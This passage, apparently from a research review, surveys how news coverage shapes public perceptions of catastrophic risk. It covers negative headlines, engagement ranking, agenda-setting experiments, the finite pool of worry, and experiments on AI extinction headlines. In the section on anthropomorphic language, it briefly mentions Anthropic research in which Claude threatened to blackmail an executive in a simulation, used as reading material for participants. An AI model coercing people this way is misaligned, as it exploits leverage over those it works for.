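Upworthy was an unusual publisher that marketed itself as a source of positive news and wrote teasing headlines in a style later known as clickbait. Its click-through rates fell over the period, perhaps because the style was no longer new. Readers of a financial newspaper in 2026 might respond quite differently.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* provides the best evidence on whether negative headlines attract more clicks. It analysed more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and found that negative language had no effect on average. Negative headlines gained clicks on some sites and lost them on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the sites explained the difference. Five further experiments with 8,369 people suggested that the effect depends on readers' goals. People looking for credible information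 tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, which put them off. Those looking for enjoyment sometimes found it more appealing.

Because it covers so many sites, this study is a better guide to online news in general than the Upworthy result, which now seems to apply to one kind of site. It also suggests that an outlet with a serious readership could lose clicks by sensationalising a report on nuclear war or artificial intelligence.

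The effect of a negative headline on clicks also depends on whom it is negative about. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the Upworthy archive, with 164 million impressions. Negative language raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identities raised it by 5.9%, and headlines with both gained 9.9%, close to the sum of the two. Negativity about a group the reader does not belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. At Upworthy's average click rate, those increases amount to about 217 and 25 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions.

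These results examine the same readers more closely and share the archive's limits, so they are not independent confirmation. But they do suggest that some catastrophes make more clickable stories than others. A story about a nuclear threat can blame an enemy government, and one about AI can blame companies and their executives, but a story about an asteroid has nobody to blame. If the pattern holds for such stories, which nobody seems to have tested, clicks would reward coverage that presents a danger to everyone as a conflict between groups.

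### From clicks to shares

Clicking is private, but people who share a story reveal something about themselves to others. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this may be why fear and anger do little to increase clicks, although earlier studies linked them to sharing. Similarly, headlines with more moral words got fewer clicks on Upworthy, but messages with words that are both moral and emotional seem to spread further on Twitter (now X).

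Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied Twitter messages about same-sex marriage, gun control and climate change. They found that messages got about 20% more retweets for each word such as "kill", "protest" or "compassion", a pattern they called moral contagion.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more in only two of them, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. In the #MeToo collection, such tweets were shared less. The COVID-19 result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for features such as the number of followers.

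Burton and colleagues then ran a deliberately absurd test, counting how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. They found this "XYZ contagion" in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the three letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. These letters presumably don't cause people to share tweets. But longer tweets contain more of every letter, and if they also get more shares for some other reason, the letters will seem to matter. Any count of words could mislead researchers in the same way. Burton and colleagues concluded that correlations in large sets of social media data cannot establish moral contagion, but they did not conclude that it is false.

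*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages with a preregistered plan. It also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. On average, each additional moral-emotional word went with 12% more sharing (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the evidence is still correlational. If heated topics attract both emotional words and eager sharers, all 27 studies could share the same bias, and combining them would not remove it.

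Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports that moral-emotional language affected which messages people intended to share. This measures intentions rather than actual shares, but it makes it more likely that at least some of the 12% is causal.

Even a modest effect could matter a good deal, because sharing compounds. Suppose every 100 people who see a post lead to another 80 seeing it, who lead to another 64, and so on. A post that starts with 100 viewers will end with about 500. If one word makes people 12% more likely to share, each 100 viewers lead to about 90 more, and the total nearly doubles, to about 960. Real networks are messier, since the same people may see a post twice.

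The pattern is less consistent for news itself than for moral language. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found the effect in its title, but the size varied between news sites and between platforms. Talaga and colleagues studied news outlets' own Facebook posts and found that negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no overall difference in shares. Negative posts received only 10% to 13% of all engagement. The two findings can both be true, because the first concerns readers who choose an article to share, while the second concerns followers who react to whatever an outlet posts. Both studies are observational, so the differences in engagement could partly reflect a story's subject, such as an earthquake or a football result, rather than its tone.

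Fear may also affect sharing differently from clicking. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that fear drove the spread of messages in one of the debates it covered. Moral-emotional wording could backfire in that debate, while in others it spread widely or had little effect. One debate is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to generalise from Upworthy, where fear reduced clicks.

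### How engagement ranking works

Most social media platforms use an algorithm to choose which posts appear near the top of a user's feed. The algorithm usually orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching, which is called engagement ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes the procedure, which is similar on all the large platforms.

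The system first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, it estimates the probability of each action the user might take, such as liking, commenting or sharing. It bases these estimates mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results to get the post's score, and ranks the posts from highest to lowest. Finally, it makes adjustments, for example to stop one person's posts from filling the feed or to push down posts the company considers harmful.

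The weight given to each type of engagement can determine which stories rank highest. In the invented example below, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Weighted score | Score if all weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28 | 0.111 |
| An angry post about a politician | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0.78 | 0.070 |

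The user is more than three times as likely to like the photo, but the angry post ranks first because people argue about it and share it. If every type of response had equal weight, the photo would rank first. The system learns which posts get responses, so bad news will rise if it gets more of the responses that the company counts, even though no rule favours anger or bad news.

YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected viewing time because creators had filled the site with misleading and sexualised preview images. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that scored "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family. The following year it found that widely shared posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that posts that provoked outrage were reaching more people.

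Engagement ranking also changes what people write. American politicians became less civil on social media once they learned that uncivil posts got more attention. Newspaper editors who see their angriest headlines spread furthest on Facebook could likewise run angrier headlines on the front page, where people who never use Facebook would see them.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested one such system, Twitter's ranking algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions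 about each tweet. This design accounts for the possibility that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts.

The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also expressed more sadness (0.22), anxiety (0.23) and hostility towards their authors' political opponents (0.24), who were sometimes on the reader's own side. The difference in anger was largest among political tweets, at 0.75. Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of the recent ones.

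The algorithm affected readers' own emotions less than it affected the emotions expressed in the tweets they saw. Its tweets left people angrier (0.27), slightly more anxious (0.12) and slightly sadder (0.09), but also slightly happier (0.12). If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen tweet from the algorithm would make a reader more anxious than a randomly chosen recent tweet about 53% of the time. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms have an incentive to keep users coming back. Instead, it selected tweets that evoked stronger emotions of all four kinds, especially anger.

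Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they preferred the algorithm's choices by a very small margin (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18). Yet Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. People can evidently keep reading political posts they would rather not see. This weakens the common defence that engagement ranking simply gives users what they want, at least for political posts.

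When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became happier and less angry, sad and anxious. It also became more one-sided. Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

The audit compares two whole selections of tweets, so it can't show which part of Twitter's ranking produced the difference. Participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and had to agree to install the extension. They rated about twenty tweets one by one, which is an unusual way to read a feed and may have made them notice feelings they would otherwise have missed. Their ratings recorded immediate reactions to single tweets, so experiments that change people's feeds for weeks are a better test of lasting effects.

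### From a selection pressure to a belief

Together these studies show a selection pressure, meaning a small, repeated advantage that changes the mix of what people see even if no editor or engineer intends it. The present evidence for this advantage is clearer for anger, disapproval and attacks on other groups than for fear. The advantage also varies between sites and may disappear among readers who want reliable information. Coverage of extinction could therefore benefit when the story has a villain, but a story that is only frightening could gain little or nothing.

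None of the studies measured whether anyone came to think that civilisation is more likely to collapse. Milli and colleagues came closest, but they asked about emotions and political groups, not expectations. Robertson and colleagues explicitly made no claim about what readers felt. Their data also leave out most of the people a headline might influence, because more than 98% of impressions ended without a click. If someone sees a headline about the end of the world and doesn't click, these tests record a failure for the headline, even if seeing it made that outcome seem more likely to the reader.

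## Experiments on the amount and placement of coverage

People who never click on a story may still notice how often a subject comes up and whether it leads the news. This could affect how much attention they pay to a danger, how important they think it is compared with other problems, and how likely they think it is. Experiments provide good evidence of the first two effects, but hardly any have measured the third.

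### Newscasts with extra stories

In November 1980, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news at Yale University on four consecutive days. The viewers thought they were watching the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had inserted old stories from a television archive. Some viewers saw several stories about weaknesses in American defence, while others saw none. Everyone rated the importance of eight national problems before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 1981 with three topics. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* reports these results:

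| Topic of the extra stories | Viewers who saw them | Extra coverage over the four days | Change in the topic's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (1980) | 13 | 4 stories, 18 minutes | Sixth to second |
| Defence (1981) | 15 | 5 stories, 17 minutes | Sixth to fourth |
| Pollution (1981) | 14 | 5 stories, 15 minutes | Fifth to second |
| Inflation (1981) | 15 | 8 stories, 21 minutes | No significant effect on importance |

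The rankings of defence and pollution did not change among viewers who saw no stories about them. Inflation's rating probably had little room to rise, because it already averaged 18.5 out of 20 among viewers. Extinction's rating would have much more room, since few people name it as a pressing national problem.

The effective size of the groups was even smaller than the number of participants suggests, because the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of five to ten people. Each session watched together and sometimes chatted, so one talkative viewer could influence a large part of a group. In 1981 each group had only three sessions. The repeated result for defence makes a fluke less likely, and Iyengar and colleagues report that two further experiments also supported agenda-setting. But the exact changes in rank don't reliably show how large the effect is.

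The experiments also changed what viewers learned about defence, not just how much coverage they saw. Many of the defence stories described weaknesses, such as recruits who struggled with advanced equipment. Viewers may have rated defence as more important because they learned it was in a bad state, rather than because it came up often. However, viewers who remembered more of the stories did not raise their ratings more, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Viewers who silently argued with the stories changed their ratings least, and they tended to know more about politics. If the same is true of extinction, a subject most people know little about, coverage could strongly affect how important they think it is.

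The extra stories also changed how viewers judged the president, an effect called priming. Among viewers who saw the defence stories in 1981, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated at 0.88 with overall ratings of him, compared with 0.53 among those who did not. The difference was similar for inflation (0.63 and 0.39), although viewers had not come to see inflation as more important. Heavy coverage of nuclear weapons or AI might therefore lead voters to judge a government by its handling of those dangers, even if they did not think a catastrophe was any more likely.

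In *Messages Received*, Bartels (1993) called laboratory studies like these the most convincing evidence of media effects at the time, but warned that their results might not hold outside the laboratory. The Yale viewers could not change the channel, and they watched inserted stories that no other outlet was discussing that week.

### Three extra articles and the national conversation

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran 35 experiments with real news outlets. Over almost five years they recruited 48 American outlets, most of them small. For each experiment, they chose one of eleven policy areas, such as climate, immigration or jobs. Two to five outlets then agreed on a specific subject within that area and prepared articles. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, and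 randomly chose the one in which the outlets would publish. If outlets had chosen the week themselves, they might have published when people were already talking about the subject.

Each experiment produced about three extra articles on average. These led to about 13,000 extra Twitter posts in the policy area over the following week, equal to 63% of a normal day's posts or about 10% of a normal week's. Posts rose by 19% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth. The number of different people posting rose by 24% on the first day, so the articles drew new people into the discussion.

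This is strong evidence that coverage affects what people discuss and that the effect of a few articles fades within days. It is much weaker evidence that coverage changes what they believe. The balance of opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the views in the articles, but King and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. People who already agreed may instead have become more willing to say so.

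The articles also had to be ones editors could hold for a randomly chosen week. That would suit a long report on pandemic preparedness but not a nuclear alert. The researchers favoured quiet weeks, so the effect could be smaller when a war or an election dominates the news. But larger outlets may have larger effects. After one *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day, though the researchers chose that example themselves and it was not part of the experiment.

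### Front-page places that depended on timing

Placement is hard to separate from amount, because broadcasters usually give a big story both the first slot and more time. The Yale experiments of 1980 and 1981 provide no evidence on the separate effect of placement, since the researchers put all the extra stories in the middle of the newscast. *News That Matters* describes later experiments in which Iyengar and Kinder also changed the order of stories, but the book's central conclusion is that extended coverage makes an issue more important to viewers.

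Financial news provides a cleaner test. The Bloomberg terminal, a news and data service used by more than 300,000 finance professionals, keeps up to three articles fixed at the top of its news screen while the others scroll down. Articles that the editors mark as most important always get one of these places. Those in the next category get one only if a place is free when they are published. For example, an article about a proposed takeover of T-Mobile did not get a place, but one about an outbreak of *E. coli* at the restaurant chain Chipotle did. Whether an article in this second category reached the "front page" therefore depended on how much other news there was, not on its content.

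Fedyk (2024), in *Front‐Page News*, found that trading in a company's shares was 240% higher in the first ten minutes after a front-page article about it than after an equally important article elsewhere, and price movements were 176% larger.

The main worry is that the front-page articles were more newsworthy. For an earlier version of the paper, *Front Page News* (2017), Fedyk showed headlines to 150 finance professionals without revealing where they had appeared. The professionals picked the front-page headline as the one with more impact 48% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They picked headlines from the editors' top category over those from the second 61% of the time, so they could recognise real differences. Articles that missed the front page got no stronger reaction in quiet periods than in busy ones. This is evidence against another explanation, that traders react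 more to any article when little else is happening, which is also when front-page places are free.

Fedyk measured trading rather than beliefs about danger. Prices fully reflected front-page news within an hour but took more than two days to reflect the other news. Placement thus changed how fast traders reacted to the information more than what they eventually concluded from it. Traders can make money by finding news that others have missed. Ordinary readers who overlook a report on pandemic risk on page 20 have no such reason to go back for it, so placement might have a lasting effect on their beliefs.

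Prominent placement, on a front page or near the top of a feed, can also raise a population's average estimate of a danger because more people see the story, even if it is no more persuasive there. Suppose a report raises each reader's estimate of the chance of collapse by five percentage points. The population's average rises by 0.2 points if 4% see the report on an inside page, and by 1 point if 20% see it on the front page. Readers might also treat the position as a sign that the danger is serious, just as McCombs and Shaw believed readers use it to judge an issue's importance. Trading data cannot separate these two effects.

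### When one story displaces another

A newscast has a fixed length, so extra coverage of one danger usually means less coverage of something else. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people in India on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, and the American government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks covered a similar Indian storm, and the government gave its victims relief.

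*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. About 10% appeared on the main networks' evening news, and about 20% received American relief. Disasters that happened during the Olympic Games were 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. The Games don't affect how badly a disaster hurts people, so they probably displaced the coverage.

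Most disasters were either so large that they would receive relief without news coverage or so small that they would not receive it even with coverage. Coverage made the most difference to disasters that reached the news only when there was little other news. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that it raised the chance of relief for these disasters by 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 100 points. They thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to be above 16 points.

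The pattern held when the researchers dropped the third of each year's disasters that faced the most competing news. This weakens the objection that big news events may distract officials directly, regardless of how much coverage the disaster gets. The study measures government decisions but can't show why officials responded. They may have responded to public pressure or wanted good publicity, and the public may not have changed its view of the danger.

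Sudden disasters get news coverage more easily than slow ones. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that for every person killed by a volcano, a drought had to kill 40,000 to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million articles from 123 countries, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got much of the attention and floods, droughts and extreme temperatures got less. A gradual route to collapse, such as decades of failing harvests, may therefore get less coverage than a sudden one that is no more dangerous.

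Coverage of one danger can also make coverage of another more likely. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on a different continent in the previous three days.

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so those who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Researchers call this idea the finite pool of worry. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually strong test of it, because a new threat came to dominate the news within weeks.

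*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Over roughly that period, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Yet three of the four measures of perceived seriousness of climate change did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Three months into lockdown, 55% considered it a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% chose COVID-19.

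No comparison group lived through those fourteen months without a pandemic. Climate protests and Australian wildfires also made news in that time, and they could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. But people who had heard about these events did not change their views more than others.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Weber's participation in the study makes the negative result for worry more persuasive. An early summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports that people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about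 climate change. Perhaps worry about one threat increases worry about others, or perhaps some people were more anxious about everything at the time.

Some studies that appear to support a finite pool of worry measured attention rather than worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) found fewer tweets about climate change when there were more COVID-19 cases and deaths. But people who stop tweeting about a danger may still be worried about it.

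Some evidence that one worry displaces another is harder to dismiss. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites studies in which concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, and fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic. It also cites a large survey experiment in which Europeans became less supportive of climate policies when the text mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. However, someone can give climate policy a lower priority for now while thinking the danger just as great. In the paper's own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49% were worried about suffering climate-related weather within three years. There is no pre-war figure for comparison, but many people clearly still worried about climate change during the war.

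A surge of extinction stories would thus probably draw attention away from other subjects, but it would not necessarily make people worry less about them. Researchers have directly tested a special case, the claim that talk of extinction from AI lowers concern about AI's present harms.

### The missing measurements of probability

*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with the German news site Focus Online, each with more than 3,000 participants. The experiments randomly varied whether people saw true or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. This had large effects on people's factual beliefs, such as whether crime was falling, but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

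Readers might likewise adopt an extinction probability that a trusted outlet prints. But the German experiments varied the content of the news, not its frequency or prominence, and nobody can look up the correct probability of extinction as they can look up crime figures.

None of the experiments described here varied the amount or placement of stories about extinction or civilisational collapse, or asked people how likely either was. Biały and colleagues found that even artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI in most extinction scenarios, was almost absent from the empirical studies of public attitudes they reviewed.

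King and colleagues' method could fill this gap. Outlets could hold a story about a threat to humanity until a randomly chosen week, and researchers could then ask people how important they thought the threat was and, separately, how likely. They would need to repeat this with many stories, so that the effects of other events averaged out. They would also need to survey the outlets' own readers, because most people in a national sample would not have seen the story. Reliably detecting an average rise of 0.02 standard deviations in a national sample would take about 40,000 respondents in each of the two weeks being compared.

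## Experiments with news about extinction from AI

People who read headlines about extinction from AI become somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause human extinction, but mostly stay as concerned as before about the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi found this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

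The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style was the same for every topic.

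Participants in the first study then rated harms and benefits by "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" them. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they later suspected that it mixed how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. So in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study they asked all three questions.

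The table below gives the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the asterisks mark only effects that remain significant after an adjustment for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
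| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.25 points is equivalent to one reader in four giving an answer one step higher. The rise appeared in two separate samples, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but its size is less certain. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

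It is harder to tell whether the headlines made people think an existential catastrophe was more likely. The capability question contains the words "how likely", so the answers probably reflect perceived likelihood to some extent. But readers could decide that AI is capable of ending humanity without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood directly in the second and third studies, but the main text of their article gives no estimate of how the extinction headlines affected the perceived likelihood of existential harm. They also recorded how participants felt about AI and whether participants signed a petition for its responsible development, although the main text concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about one kind of belief, and the published account has much less on emotion or action.

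### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction talk often argue that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This distraction hypothesis is partly about public concern, but usually also about the attention of companies and governments. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), the Nature editorial that Price was answering, gives two reasons for its title. It argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build one, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

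Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, make the case more sharply in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want regulators to deal with harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They accuse corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* covers a paper by academic ethicists, who also blame reporters for inviting such predictions.

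Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes a milder argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention when existing models already need governing.

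*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms as two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms.

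Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise, that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. They also doubt that more investment must draw resources away from present problems, since some of it could help pay for solving them. These are fair objections to the evidence, though a lack of evidence for these effects is only weak evidence against them. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI.

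### What the headline experiments can test

Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of the hypothesis that concerns public opinion. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give lower ratings to immediate harms than people who read nothing. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms in the table are increases, including the only one that remained significant after adjustment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

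The exception is the second study, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result only just missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051), so it still deserves attention. It did not recur in the third study, where the true effect, judging by the P-value, could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The studies might differ because half the participants in the second were British and all those in the third were American, or the fall in the second might have been chance. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if extinction headlines do make immediate harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

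Critics could reply that distraction depends on how concerned people are about one kind of harm relative to the other. In the first study, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harms by 0.28 points and immediate harms by 0.18, narrowing the gap between the two ratings by 0.1. In the third study, the gap narrowed by 0.13 on the same scale. People with limited time or money to give might therefore devote a smaller share to immediate harms, even though their concern about bias or job losses had not fallen.

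The comparison group also determines what an experiment measures. Comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read nothing measures the effect of adding those headlines to a person's day. But if an editor has room for only one AI story, an extinction story replaces another, perhaps one about faulty facial recognition. To measure the effect of that replacement, researchers should compare readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but their main text does not report that comparison.

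Experiments with a single brief exposure cannot show whether extinction stories displace others in the news, because the researchers decided what participants saw. Displacement does happen in the news more generally, and Eisensee and Strömberg found that the Olympics pushed disasters off the evening news. Extinction stories have probably displaced little, because fewer than 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected mentioned existential risk. They also would not necessarily replace other AI stories. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, suggests that they might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms.

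These data leave the claim about policy time largely untested. A committee that spends a month on rogue superintelligence has a month less for housing discrimination, even if every voter cares about both. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare what legislators and regulators worked on before and after extinction talk surged, and separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the technology itself. Hoes was careful about this in a University of Zurich press release, saying that people can debate distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

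### Eight pages about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages, a stronger treatment than a headline. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how people see it. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and research by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive in a simulation.

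The 97 Doomsday readers in the analysis, all Americans without a computing background, became more negative about AI's effect on society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and less confident that safety testing works, by 0.32 points. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the first change was real than if there was no change, and 37 times more likely for the second. For fear of losing control over AI, the ratio was 0.68, which favours neither explanation.

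Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier answers. For two of the three topics, they also asked different questions before and after. On AI, people first said whether they agreed that humans may become overly reliant on it, and afterwards whether they agreed that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement could fall simply because the second claim is more extreme.

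The other four groups in the experiment provide a rough check. They answered the same questions but read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems.

| Change after reading | Doomsday packet | Four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

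Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, which suggests that the later questions were harder to agree with. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, who probably ended the session more worried about losing control than people who read something neutral, even though their average had gone down. Confidence in safety testing also appears to have fallen further when compared with the neutral readers, by around half a point. These figures are only indicative, because Hou and colleagues did not make this comparison and the neutral packets may have reassured people.

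In the main experiment, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' views. This suggests that, in news about extinction, what an article reports may matter more than whether it describes a model as "wanting" things. But Hou and colleagues did not ask readers how likely they thought extinction was, and the Doomsday packet covered several dangers at once.

### Real articles and videos

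In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people, divided them into ten groups of 50, and gave each group a real news article or video about extinction from AI. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading or watching it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory campaigns to inform the public about threats to human existence, so it has an interest in finding that media coverage works.

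Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in that time. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of people added AI to their list or moved it up, with an average of 40%. These figures measure changes in how people ranked AI as a possible cause of extinction, not how many came to think extinction more likely. People who have just read an article about AI may list it only because it comes to mind easily, and this effect may last no longer than their memory of the article.

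The Observatory's scoring also classed a higher place for AI as a success but treated a lower place the same as no change. Some people answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so a few would count as successes even if the article had no effect. The average probability avoids this problem because rises and falls cancel out. But a few large changes can strongly affect an average. If one person in ten raised their estimate by 68 points and nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by the same 6.8 points.

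In April 2023 the Observatory ran a second test with 350 Americans and seven items. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by between 4 and 11 points, and concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of people who moved AI up their list or added it was highest for *The Economist*, at 52%, compared with about 30% after the two Fox News items. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence. That may be true, but the outlets also published different stories. The largest rise in estimated probability followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and one of the smallest followed another *Time* article, so the outlet's reputation cannot be the whole explanation. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on each percentage is about 14 points either way.

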